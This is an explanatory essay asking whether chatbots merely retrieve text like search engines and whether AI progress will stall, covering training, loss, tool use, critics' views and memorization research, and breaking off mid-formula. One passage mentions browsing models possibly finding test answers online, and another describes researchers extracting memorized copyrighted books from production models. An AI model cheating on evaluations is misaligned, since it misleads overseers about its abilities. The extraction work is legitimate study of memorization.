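# Will AI progress stall, and are chatbots more than search engines with a conversational interface?

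## How does a chatbot produce an answer, and how does a search engine?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022; others include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each uses a large language model, a neural network (layers of simple numerical units joined by adjustable connections) that developers have trained on an enormous quantity of text. A search engine, an older kind of program, finds existing web pages that match a query and lists them. People use both for many of the same tasks, and chatbots now often run searches too, so a chatbot can seem like a friendlier search engine. People disagree about whether that description is right and about how much further the technology behind chatbots can improve. Both disputes depend on how chatbots produce their answers.

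Take someone in Paris who types "Where can I get my bike repaired near here?" into each.

### From crawler to ranked list

Google does most of its work before anyone enters a question. Google explains in a guide for website owners that there is no central register of web pages, so its crawler, Googlebot, finds them by following links from pages it has already fetched and by using lists that site owners submit. It fetches billions of pages and skips many others because their owners forbid it or they require a login. Google's software then analyzes the words, titles and images on each page, groups near-identical pages and picks one to represent the group, and records details such as the page's language and the country it concerns. It stores all this in a database spread over thousands of computers, which does roughly the job of the index at the back of a book. Google says this index covers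 hundreds of billions of pages.

Only the last stage happens while the user waits. The software searches the index for pages that match the query and ranks them by what the guide calls "hundreds of factors", including the user's location, language and device. In the guide's example, a search for bicycle repair brings up different results in Paris and in Hong Kong.

Google gives the cyclist a list of documents with addresses. Somebody other than Google wrote each document, and the cyclist can open one, see whose page it is and judge whether the opening hours look current. In his essay *Search still matters*, William Hersh (2024), a researcher on medical information retrieval, stresses that he wants to know who wrote something and where it appeared before he relies on it. When a chatbot gives no references, he can't tell which source text lies behind a sentence. Hersh also mentions that Google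 and Bing now place AI-generated text above their results, and that he scrolls past it. The term "search engine" here means the index and the ranking, without that added text.

### From tokens to a sentence

We can also put the question to a language model with no search attached. gpt-oss-120b is a convenient example because OpenAI published its weights for anyone to download and described how it built the model in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It is small and dated by the standards of late 2026, but it is a transformer, the design most leading models use.

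The software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with a number from a fixed list of 201,088. A common word such as "bike" is probably a single token, while an unusual street name may take several. These numbers pass through 36 layers of arithmetic. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information between positions in the text, so that what the network computes at "repaired" can depend on "bike". The last layer produces a probability for each of the 201,088 tokens being next. The software draws one at random, roughly in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and sends the longer text through again. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds, and because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers.

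A chatbot's basic procedure is to generate one token at a time, though engineers have found ways to speed this up. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six fully open models, describes an add-on that speeds up generation by up to 2.2 times. The team calls the add-on lossless, meaning that it does not degrade the output.

A model turns input into probabilities using its weights, which are numbers that set the strengths of the connections in its network. The model gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion weights, in a file of about 65 gigabytes that fits on a single high-end graphics processor. The weights stay fixed while the model answers, and the process doesn't involve opening a web page or consulting a stored copy of one.

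The model can't interpret the cyclist's "near here" unless the surrounding software supplies a location. If the cyclist adds "in Paris", the model will produce shop names and streets that are probable given its training text, which for gpt-oss ends in June 2024. Some may belong to real shops that are still open, while others may only sound as if they do, and the wording doesn't reliably show which are which. OpenAI measured this general weakness on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. Without browsing, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8 percent correctly and 78.2 percent incorrectly. OpenAI expected a poor result because smaller models know less about the world than the largest ones and invent more.

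### Where the weights come from

The weights start out as more or less random numbers. In pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage, developers run text through the network, compare its prediction at each position with the token that actually comes next, and shift all the weights slightly to make the actual token more probable. Each shift draws on a large batch of text, and the developers repeat the step until they have worked through the whole collection. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* went through 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, program code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, then another 1.9 trillion of more carefully chosen material. Some of this text was synthetic. The team's pipelines generated about 10 trillion tokens for pretraining, including worked solutions and rewritten documents.

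Much of the rest is collected by crawling, as the pages in a search index are. The pretraining data for *Olmo 3* (2025), another fully open model, come largely from crawled sources. But a search engine stores a crawled page so that it can retrieve it later, whereas pretraining uses the page to adjust the model's weights. The K2 Team's 7-billion-parameter model occupies 18 gigabytes after pretraining on about 22 trillion tokens, or less than one byte of weights per thousand tokens of text. The flagship occupies 758 gigabytes, or about 50 bytes per thousand tokens. Since a thousand tokens of English run to several hundred words, the weights cannot hold a word-for-word copy of everything, even allowing for a good deal of repetition in the corpus. They may still hold particular passages, and experiments are needed to determine how much they hold and in what form.

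Developers track pretraining by a quantity called loss. It is the average, over many tokens of text held out from training, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss = average of −log p(next token)

Suppose the held-out text contains the words "flat tire", and after "flat" the model gives "tire" a probability of 0.5. The loss on that token is −log 0.5, or 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If the probability were 0.25, the loss would be 1.39. The average loss over two tokens, one with each probability, is 1.04. The loss would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, but no model can do that on ordinary text, because a sentence that begins "The shop opens at" can continue in several ways.

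The loss is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4, or a choice among four such tokens.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of several models on text from OpenAI's internal codebase. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models are below 0.8. If those are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the right token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then to more than 45. Pachocki argues that large new abilities arrived with these seemingly small improvements, though he adds that nobody could tell beforehand which ability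 would appear at which loss.

Loss has limits as a measure of progress. It depends on the test text and on how the model splits text into tokens, so figures from different developers can't be compared directly, as Pachocki and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agree in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A low loss also isn't evidence that a model's statements are true, as Google DeepMind researchers caution in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (2026). A falsehood that people often repeat is easy to predict. Loss also leaves out everything developers do to a model after pretraining, which by 2026 is a great deal.

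### From text predictor to problem solver

A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Given the cyclist's question, it might well add two more like it, as a forum page would. Post-training turns it into a model that answers questions. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model further on examples of good responses. In the other, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, these are scored, and training shifts the weights toward the attempts that scored well. The score may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. For the K2 flagship, the team trained five separate versions in this way, including one for search and one for scientific reasoning, then merged their weights into a single model.

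Reinforcement learning with checked answers also led to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives high up until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning answers "a sugar cube" and then gives a long, poor explanation of why that fits. A reasoning model lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares each with the clues and settles on the coffee bean. This example doesn't show how often reasoning works. The model generates the intermediate steps one token at a time, just as it generates any other text, but each token becomes part of the input for every later one and adds another pass through the network.

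Longer chains of reasoning can greatly improve a model's answers. The model gpt-oss-120b runs at low, medium or high reasoning effort, depending on a keyword in its instructions. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, it scored 50.4 percent at low effort and 92.5 percent at high effort, with the same weights and no outside help. But longer chains don't guarantee better answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that reasoning systems sometimes produce irrelevant or repetitive steps that don't bring them closer to a solution.

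Outsiders can learn only a limited amount about these stages. *What Carries Forward* (2026), a survey of what developers disclosed about pretraining in 41 model releases, found that 37 gave adequate information on the amount of data, but only three did so on the subject areas it came from. None met the survey's standard for reporting overlap between the training data and the tests developers used to score the model. This makes it harder to tell whether a correct answer was already in the training text.

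### Search, code and many steps

In 2026, the cyclist will most likely be using a chatbot that can search. The model produces a search request, ordinary software sends it to a search engine, and the results are added to the model's input as text that the user does not see. The model then generates its answer from the longer input. The programmer Simon Willison described this arrangement when it was new, in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"* (2023), and compared it to running the search yourself and pasting the results into the conversation.

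According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, sends them to outside search providers, and may send narrower ones after the first results come in. A request for restaurants "near me", from an internet address in San Francisco, can become the query "top restaurants San Francisco"; the Parisian's bicycle question would be handled the same way. In the version for companies and universities, queries may go to Bing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*. The product therefore includes a real search engine, with an index and a ranking. With search, the answer can name a shop that opened last month and link to its page. But search also allows a new kind of error, because the model may add things that the pages do not contain. Willison found the early chatbots of Microsoft and Google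 doing this, and OpenAI still advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer.

Other tools work the same way. If the model writes a short program, the software runs it and returns the output, so exact arithmetic no longer depends on token probabilities. Developers call the product an agent when this cycle of request and result repeats for dozens or hundreds of steps, with a memory for notes and perhaps control of a browser. The model's weights stay the same throughout, while the text it has in front of it grows.

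The software that supplies tools, memory and instructions around a model in a test is the harness, and it can change the score considerably. OpenAI ran gpt-oss-120b on several tests with and without tools:

| Test (percent correct) | Low effort, no tools | Low effort, with tools | High effort, no tools | High effort, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 50.4 | 72.9 | 92.5 | 97.9 |
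| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67.1 | 68.1 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 5.2 | 9.1 | 14.9 | 19.0 |

Tools raise the mathematics score by more than 20 points at low effort but barely change the science score. A bad test harness can also lower a model's score. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) traces failures of gpt-oss-120b in published test logs to calls to tools that the harness had never defined. Whenever the model edited a file, it called an editing tool from its training, whether or not the harness provided it. A model that can browse may also find the test's answers online. In its biology tests with browsing, OpenAI blocked a list of websites and inspected the transcripts for cheating.

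An AI model is different from an AI system, although people use the terms interchangeably in everyday speech. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed hundreds of papers and official documents and found the terms used somewhat inconsistently. It proposes that a model consists of the trained parameters (the weights) and the architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface. By these definitions, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. When a chatbot answers the cyclist correctly, the answer may come from the model's weights, the search engine it called, or both. A test cannot show which unless it records which parts were switched on.

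The dispute over search engines is about whether a recent chatbot does anything more than find, blend and reword what its training text or a live search already contains. The retrieval claim is that it does not. The other dispute is about whether progress in AI will soon stall, either by slowing down markedly or by nearly stopping. The two are connected because, if the retrieval claim is right, a model cannot get beyond its sources, and improvement should end once developers have used those sources up. But a model that does far more than retrieve could still stop improving for lack of chips, electricity or money.

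## What do people mean when they call a chatbot a search engine?

Hardly anyone believes the literal version of the retrieval claim, in which a chatbot holds a finished reply to every question it can handle and looks up the right one. Long before ChatGPT, philosophers worked out what such a machine would need, and their answer narrows what the more serious versions of the claim can mean.

### A stored reply for every question

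*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, criticizes the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if a judge who converses with it by text can't tell it from a person. Block imagined a team of programmers who write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When the judge types a first line, the machine finds a conversation that opens with it and types the second line. After the judge's next remark, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up. The machine would pass the test, but Block thought it was about as intelligent as a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. He concluded that good conversation doesn't prove intelligence and that it matters how a machine produces its replies.

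Block knew that nobody could build the table, but his argument only required the machine to be possible in principle. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied, in papers from 2007 and 2014, that the table's physical size matters. The number of possible conversations multiplies with every added word, so even a table as large as the universe would cover only a short exchange. A judge can therefore rule out a table if the machine passes a longer test.

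A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^20, or 10^80, possible 20-word sequences, about as many as the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of them are gibberish. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per character, which implies about 2^100, or 10^30, plausible sentences of 100 characters. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, equivalent to fewer than a trillion sentences of that length. Even if those sentences were all different, they would make up less than one in a billion billion of the plausible ones.

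A chatbot that gives sensible answers to arbitrary new questions can't be looking up complete answers. It could still do that for common questions, so a correct answer to a common question is weak evidence that the chatbot does more than look answers up.

### Words, plans and programs

A chatbot composes new text, so the dispute is over what it recombines and how much the result can differ from the originals. The best-known critics of chatbots disagree about this, and several think a chatbot is worse than a search engine.

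The linguist Emily Bender says chatbots piece together word forms. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the critics their most famous phrase. "Stochastic" means random, and Bender's lecture slides define such a parrot as a system for "haphazardly stitching together linguistic forms" from its training data without any reference to meaning. She was still as critical in November 2024, when she wrote in *Information literacy and chatbots as search* that a language model used for search gives correct answers "just by chance". She added that a model that is right 95 percent of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will stop checking. She doesn't think live search solves the problem, partly because users can't easily tell what a summary has left out.

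A fair reading of "by chance" is that training rewards plausible wording, and a statement is true only when the plausible wording happens to be true. The phrase can't mean that correct answers are rare, given how well gpt-oss-120b did at contest mathematics without tools. The fair reading describes pretraining well but describes reinforcement learning with checked answers badly, because there developers reward correct results. Bender's point about meaning is separate, and test scores can't settle it, because she could consistently accept that a model had solved a new problem and deny that it understood any of the solution.

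The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the comparison with search at the end of 2022. In *Is ChatGPT Really a "Code Red" for Google Search?*, he wrote that search engines are databases, which their owners can update entry by entry, while language models predict bits of text from other bits and join pieces that may not belong together. He asked YouChat, a chatbot built for search, for an early-2000s British comedy about Orthodox Jews. It offered *A Mighty Wind* and correctly gave its director and year, but the film isn't British or about Orthodox Jews.

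Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, is more interested in solutions than in facts. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he calls what language models do "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns a record exactly as someone entered it, whereas a model rebuilds a probable answer word by word and can't guarantee an exact copy even of text it has memorized. He thinks this inexactness accounts for both the models' creativity and their errors. Retrieval also makes reasoning hard to recognize, just as an interviewer may not know whether a job candidate who explains why manhole covers are round worked out the answer or read it in a list of interview questions.

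To separate the two, his group used Blocks World, a standard planning exercise in which stacks of toy blocks must be rearranged into a target layout. GPT-4 produced correct plans about 30 percent of the time. When the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions without changing the problems' logic, GPT-4's performance collapsed, though such disguises don't affect ordinary planning programs. This is good evidence that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar wording, but GPT-4 is a 2023 model. In 2024 the group tested o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model, and found a large improvement. They treated o1 as a new kind of system, built to do more than retrieve, though its accuracy still dropped considerably when the names were disguised.

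The AI researcher François Chollet has a version that concedes much more. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), he starts from word2vec, a 2013 program that represented each word as a vector (a list of numbers). Its developers found that they could do arithmetic with the vectors, although nobody had trained it for that:

V(king) − V(man) + V(woman) ≈ V(queen)

Chollet thinks that large language models contain millions of far more complex operations of this kind, which he calls vector programs. In the prompt "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", most of the words select a program, while "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. A slightly different instruction selects a slightly different program. Because the stored material forms a continuous space, a user can also retrieve points between the items that training put there, and so get "a lot more than you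 put into it", though some of it will be false or meaningless.

This is retrieval in a weak sense, because a stored program can process an input that appears nowhere in the training text. A pocket calculator retrieves its addition routine and still correctly adds numbers that nobody has added before. Chollet cares more about whether a model can build a new program when no stored one fits the task. *LLMs as a Repository of Vector Programs* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2024) quotes a December 2024 passage in which he still described models as fetching and executing stored programs. But after seeing the results of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on his ARC-AGI puzzles, he also credited it with combining such programs for a new task, which he said earlier models could not do.

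Other critics compare a language model to a social institution. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) place models in a series of technologies that runs from writing and print to library catalogs and internet search. On this view, someone who has a chatbot write a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues also compare models to markets and bureaucracies, because models reorganize information as well as summarize it, much as a price condenses many facts about supply and demand. They expect models to be least accurate in rare or entirely new situations and deny that more data and computing power will turn models into intelligent agents.

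One of the four, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, explained the mechanism on his blog. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) calls language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". They can respond to a prompt that never occurred in training because they treat different-looking contexts as similar, which statisticians call smoothing. A model asked about mending a tandem in Lyon, for instance, can draw on text about bicycles in Paris. Farrell and Shalizi restated their position in *AI as social technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and warned that a model may give no sign when a question is about something its training text barely covered.

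Calling a model a cultural technology doesn't much limit what it can produce, though. Markets produce prices that no trader worked out, and Farrell and colleagues themselves suggest that models could find patterns in human knowledge that no individual has noticed. Their account easily accommodates a model that connects two distant areas of research, but they would be surprised by one that pursued goals of its own.

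### A blurry picture of the web

In the *New Yorker* in February 2023, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the comparison its best-known image by calling ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG is a photograph that software has shrunk by discarding detail. Willison summarized the idea at the time, writing that ChatGPT compresses a vast amount of information, loses much of it, and fills the gaps with grammatical guesses. In the interview *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (Crockett, 2025), Chiang explained that a search engine gives the exact words and a link, whereas a language model rephrases them unreliably, like a person who has read the answer without really understanding it.

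Chiang doesn't appear to have changed his mind. He returned to the subject in the *Atlantic* in June 2026, arguing that chatbots are not conscious. Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* summarizes the argument in its title. The newsletter post *Copium Copitatus Omnia Copium* (2026) agrees with his conclusion but criticizes him for still treating models as mere next-word predictors.

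An early reply accepted that ChatGPT compresses text but disagreed about what it keeps. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that there are many good ways to write an encyclopedia article, and that the existing article is just one of them. The post borrows a formula from the mathematics of information:

|p| + log m ≈ K(x)

Here K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints a particular text x. The formula splits that length into |p|, the length of a program p that describes a set of m texts including x, and log m (base 2), the number of bits needed to pick x out of that set. For an encyclopedia article, p would cover what makes an article on the subject good, and the other bits would record accidents of wording. An ideal chatbot would keep p, discard the rest and produce a random member of the set. The result would be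 a different article, possibly as good as the original.

A reader commented under the post that Chiang's analogy still holds if the "picture" is the knowledge in the text rather than its exact wording. That seems right, and it means we can measure how good the copy is. An ideal chatbot would lose only the wording, but real models can also lose many facts, as gpt-oss-120b's poor SimpleQA score shows.

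### Where Chiang and Pachocki part

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki also calls a language model a compressor, but he expects better compression to bring abilities that nobody has foreseen. The two men disagree partly because they apply the word "compression" to different things.

If a model gives the next token a probability p, a standard coding method can record that token in about −log₂ p bits. For example, if the model gives "tire" a probability of 0.5 after "flat", the word takes one bit, and at 0.25 it takes two. The total over a whole text is the size of a compressed file, from which anyone with the same model can recover the exact original. A model's average loss in bits is therefore the compressed size per token, so a model that predicts a text better also compresses it into a smaller file.

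Pachocki, then, treats the model as compression software applied to new text, whereas Chiang treats the model's weights as a compressed picture and each answer as a blurry patch of it. We can test compression software on pictures its makers never saw, but we can judge a compressed picture only against its original. OpenAI measures loss on held-out text, so the model should have no stored copy to blur, although the training data may well contain very similar passages.

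The main argument against the retrieval claim starts from the fact that some tokens can be predicted only by working something out. One example is the four-digit answer to a sum that appears nowhere in the training text. A model that has only memorized other sums may do little better than guess each digit, at a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 2.3. A model that can add gives the right digits a probability near 1 and a loss near zero. Since training shifts the weights toward whatever makes the right token more probable, it should favor weights that carry out addition. If one token in a thousand is such a digit, learning to add lowers the average loss by only 0.0023. This may help explain how large gains in ability can accompany the small improvements in loss that OpenAI reports.

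Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the same argument using the example of a detective novel. When the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page, a reader who has followed the clues can predict the next word far better than one who hasn't. Sutskever concludes that to predict text well enough, a model must learn what produced it, including the reasoning of the people who wrote it.

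Chiang accepted a good part of this in his 2023 essay. He agreed that the best way to compress a text full of arithmetic is to know the rules of arithmetic, but he denied that ChatGPT had learned them, citing its poor results on sums with larger numbers. As *Copium Copitatus Omnia Copium* points out, that example is now out of date. But models became reliable at arithmetic largely by writing out the steps or calling a calculator, and Pachocki concedes that written reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss. So the example no longer supports Chiang, but the improvement doesn't show that better compression solved the problem either.

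Chiang told Crockett that reliable tools don't make the program that controls them reliable. That is a fair point about tools like calculators, but it is less convincing as an objection to written reasoning, because the same model weights generate both the steps and the answer.

Chiang and Pachocki disagree mainly about how much a model can learn from being trained to predict text. Chiang thinks it learns only surface patterns because of a fundamental problem in the design, and he cites research that found diminishing returns from more data and computing power. Pachocki thinks it keeps learning deeper regularities as its loss falls toward a minimum, which is unknown because nobody knows how unpredictable the text is.

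A falling loss doesn't show whether a model is following the clues in a text or has only learned a pattern common to similar texts. In a detective novel with ten suspects, a model that treats them all alike gives the culprit a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.3. If it has learned that the culprit in such books is often the least suspicious character, the probability might rise to one third and the loss would drop to 1.1, even though the model hasn't followed a single clue. To tell the difference, researchers would have to examine the model's inner workings, or change the clues and see whether its answer changes too.

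### From retrieval to a plateau

If chatbots only recombine what people have written, they should stop improving once developers run out of new text. That follows only if models cannot learn from anything except existing human text.

Kambhampati's own work gives a reason to doubt that premise. He recommends pairing a language model, which proposes plans, with a separate program that checks each plan and reports its faults. Developers could then train the model on the plans that passed. Kambhampati says that fine-tuning on solved planning problems merely turns planning into retrieval. Even if he is right, the model would be retrieving plans that no human had written. The checker would have supplied information missing from the original text, namely which of the model's attempts work. Reinforcement learning with checked answers already uses this kind of information in mathematics and programming.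 A person can therefore accept that models only retrieve and still expect them to improve wherever a reliable checker exists.

The premise is harder to dismiss where there is no such checker, as in Kambhampati's example of judging an essay's quality. His group also found that GPT-4's planning got worse when the model had to check its own plans, because it passed bad ones and rejected good ones. Without an outside check, synthetic text may similarly repeat what a model already contains, including its mistakes.

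The table shows what each version predicts. People who hold these views have rarely made forecasts in this form, so many entries are inferences from how they describe the models.

| Version | Altered problems | Unsolved problems | Stored content | Future progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal lookup | Failure whenever the new wording is missing from the table | No solutions | Complete replies | Ends when the supply of text does |
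| Stochastic parrot (Bender and colleagues) | Correct only where plausible wording happens to be true | Solutions only by luck | Statistics of word forms, without meaning | More fluent text, no understanding |
| Blurry JPEG (Chiang, in Crockett) | Errors where a familiar pattern is not enough | No solutions that require real reasoning | A low-resolution copy of the web | Diminishing returns until a different approach arrives |
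| Approximate retrieval (Kambhampati) | A sharp drop when familiar names disappear | Useful guesses that an outside checker must confirm | Patterns and fragments, seldom exact copies | Better guesses, but no guarantees without a checker |
| Program database (Chollet, 2023) | Success if a stored program or a close neighbor fits | Solutions that lie between known methods | Facts and millions of small programs | Wider coverage of familiar kinds of task; new kinds require combining programs |
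| Cultural technology (Farrell and colleagues) | Accuracy falls as problems become rarer | New connections within existing knowledge | A lossy summary of human culture | More useful tools, but no agents from scaling alone |
| Prediction requires understanding (Pachocki) | A shrinking drop as loss falls | More solutions as loss falls | Facts and the rules behind the text | New abilities until loss nears its unknown floor |

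## Do language models store text or procedures?

The accounts in the table differ most clearly on what a model's weights contain: finished replies, a blurred copy of the web, small programs, or the rules behind the text. Researchers can investigate this by measuring how much a network can store, getting it to reproduce stored passages, tracing an answer to the training documents that shaped it, or studying the network's calculations as it runs. Most of these methods need access that companies rarely give to their newest models, so nearly all the evidence comes from models that are small, or old by late-2026 standards.

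### How much fits

To measure capacity, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on pure noise. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048. A token of that kind carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704 bits. Noise has no pattern to learn, and a network can predict it only by storing it. After training, the researchers added up −log₂ p over all the tokens, which gives the compressed size of the data. Whatever the network saves in this way, it must have stored:

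stored bits = (number of sequences × 704) − (sum of −log₂ p over all tokens)

They repeated this with larger and larger datasets until the amount stored stopped growing. A network with 6.86 million weights leveled off at about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences. Capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight across networks with about 100,000 to 20 million weights. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra digits were not used for storage.

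Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, its capacity would be:

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

By Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, an average English token carries around four bits. The weights could therefore hold about one two-thousandth of the training text word for word if they held nothing else. This capacity estimate extrapolates from networks hundreds of times smaller, and other experiments give different figures. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured about 0.785 bits per weight in small transformers with a different design and task. But the model could hold all the text only if the capacity estimate were too low by a factor of about two thousand.

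A language model that could store only one two-thousandth of 15 trillion tokens would still have room for about 7 billion, enough for about 70,000 whole novels of 100,000 tokens each.

Real text, unlike noise, has patterns, so a model may continue a passage correctly without having stored it. A model that gives the right 31-digit answer to 2^100 may have stored the number or may have multiplied. Morris and colleagues therefore counted a passage as memorized only to the extent that a network predicted it better than a reference model that had learned the general patterns well. They trained networks on carefully deduplicated collections of web text of different sizes. Networks trained on very small collections could always complete a training passage exactly when given 32 tokens of it. Networks trained on the largest collections completed training passages exactly about as often as passages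 they had never seen, so these completions were not evidence of storage. Predictions on new text began to improve once the collection exceeded the network's capacity. One theory is that a network without room to store passages separately has to share information between them.

Song and Ye saw networks learn a rule while they still had space to memorize, so lack of room can't be the whole explanation. They used division modulo a prime number, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 ÷ 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which wraps around to 3. They trained the networks on half of the possible problems for a given prime and tested them on the other half, where stored answers are useless. Many of the smaller networks became accurate on both halves at the same time, even when they could have memorized the first. Larger ones memorized the first half and became accurate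 on the second later, a delay researchers call grokking.

The authors explain the difference by speed. In a separate experiment with random answers, the number of passes through the data that a network needed for memorization followed a simple curve:

passes ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11 f)

Here f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. The formula gives about 3,100 passes if the data would fill half the capacity, and about 37 if they would fill a tenth. A large network can therefore finish memorizing before it learns the rule, while a smaller one learns the rule first. The network size at which the two times are equal roughly tracks the size at which grokking begins. Clock arithmetic has one exact rule and hardly resembles ordinary text, but it shows clearly that training on examples alone can produce a procedure that works on new problems.

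### Books inside the weights

Copyright cases concern particular works, so an average over trillions of tokens doesn't help lawyers much. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) looked for 200 books in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. For passages throughout each book, they computed the probability that a model given 50 tokens would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires a typical probability of about 87 percent on each token. As a check, they ran the same measurement on a novel published after the models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every passage had a probability less than a trillionth of the threshold.

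Most models had stored little or nothing of most books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. It could reproduce only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, the pirated collection that the 200 books came from, yet it had stored nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it generated almost the entire book. The table shows what share of two novels lies in passages that a model would continue word for word at least once in 100 tries, or at least once in two tries.

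| Model | Book | At least 1 in 100 | At least 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had both books in their training data, so a book's presence there is not enough for a model to memorize it. Repetition is probably part of the explanation, since people quote and copy famous books all over the web. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, cites experiments in which removing duplicates reduced memorization. It also describes "mosaic" memorization, in which a model patches a passage together from several partly overlapping versions.

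Commercial models contain books as well. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8 percent of the same *Harry Potter* book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. These figures can't be used to rank the models by how much text they store, because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have stored much more than it produced. Most of the experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent of the text or less.

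For some text, a model does work like an archive, though one that keeps no reliable record of where a passage came from. How much text this applies to depends on what counts as stored. If a model completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", the words may match a training document exactly, but the name is a stock placeholder that the model could produce anywhere. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) divides the probability of an ending after its own beginning by its average probability after other beginnings. If an ending has a probability of 0.6 after its own beginning and averages 0.3 after others, the ratio is 2 and the ending is merely common. If it averages one in a billion after others, the ratio is 600 million, and the model has tied that ending to that beginning. In the largest Llama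 and OPT models tested, between 55 and 90 percent of the sequences that earlier tests would have labeled memorized were common text. This correction matters a lot for short phrases but much less for *Harry Potter*, because page after page of distinctive prose has to match.

### The documents behind an answer

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues examined the training data of two language models to find out whether the models calculate their answers or remember them. The models, made by Cohere, have 7 and 35 billion weights. Each was given 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. The models wrote out their steps for the mathematical questions.

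The direct experiment would be to delete a document, train the model again and see how the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so the researchers estimated the result with an influence function:

influence of document x on answer f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

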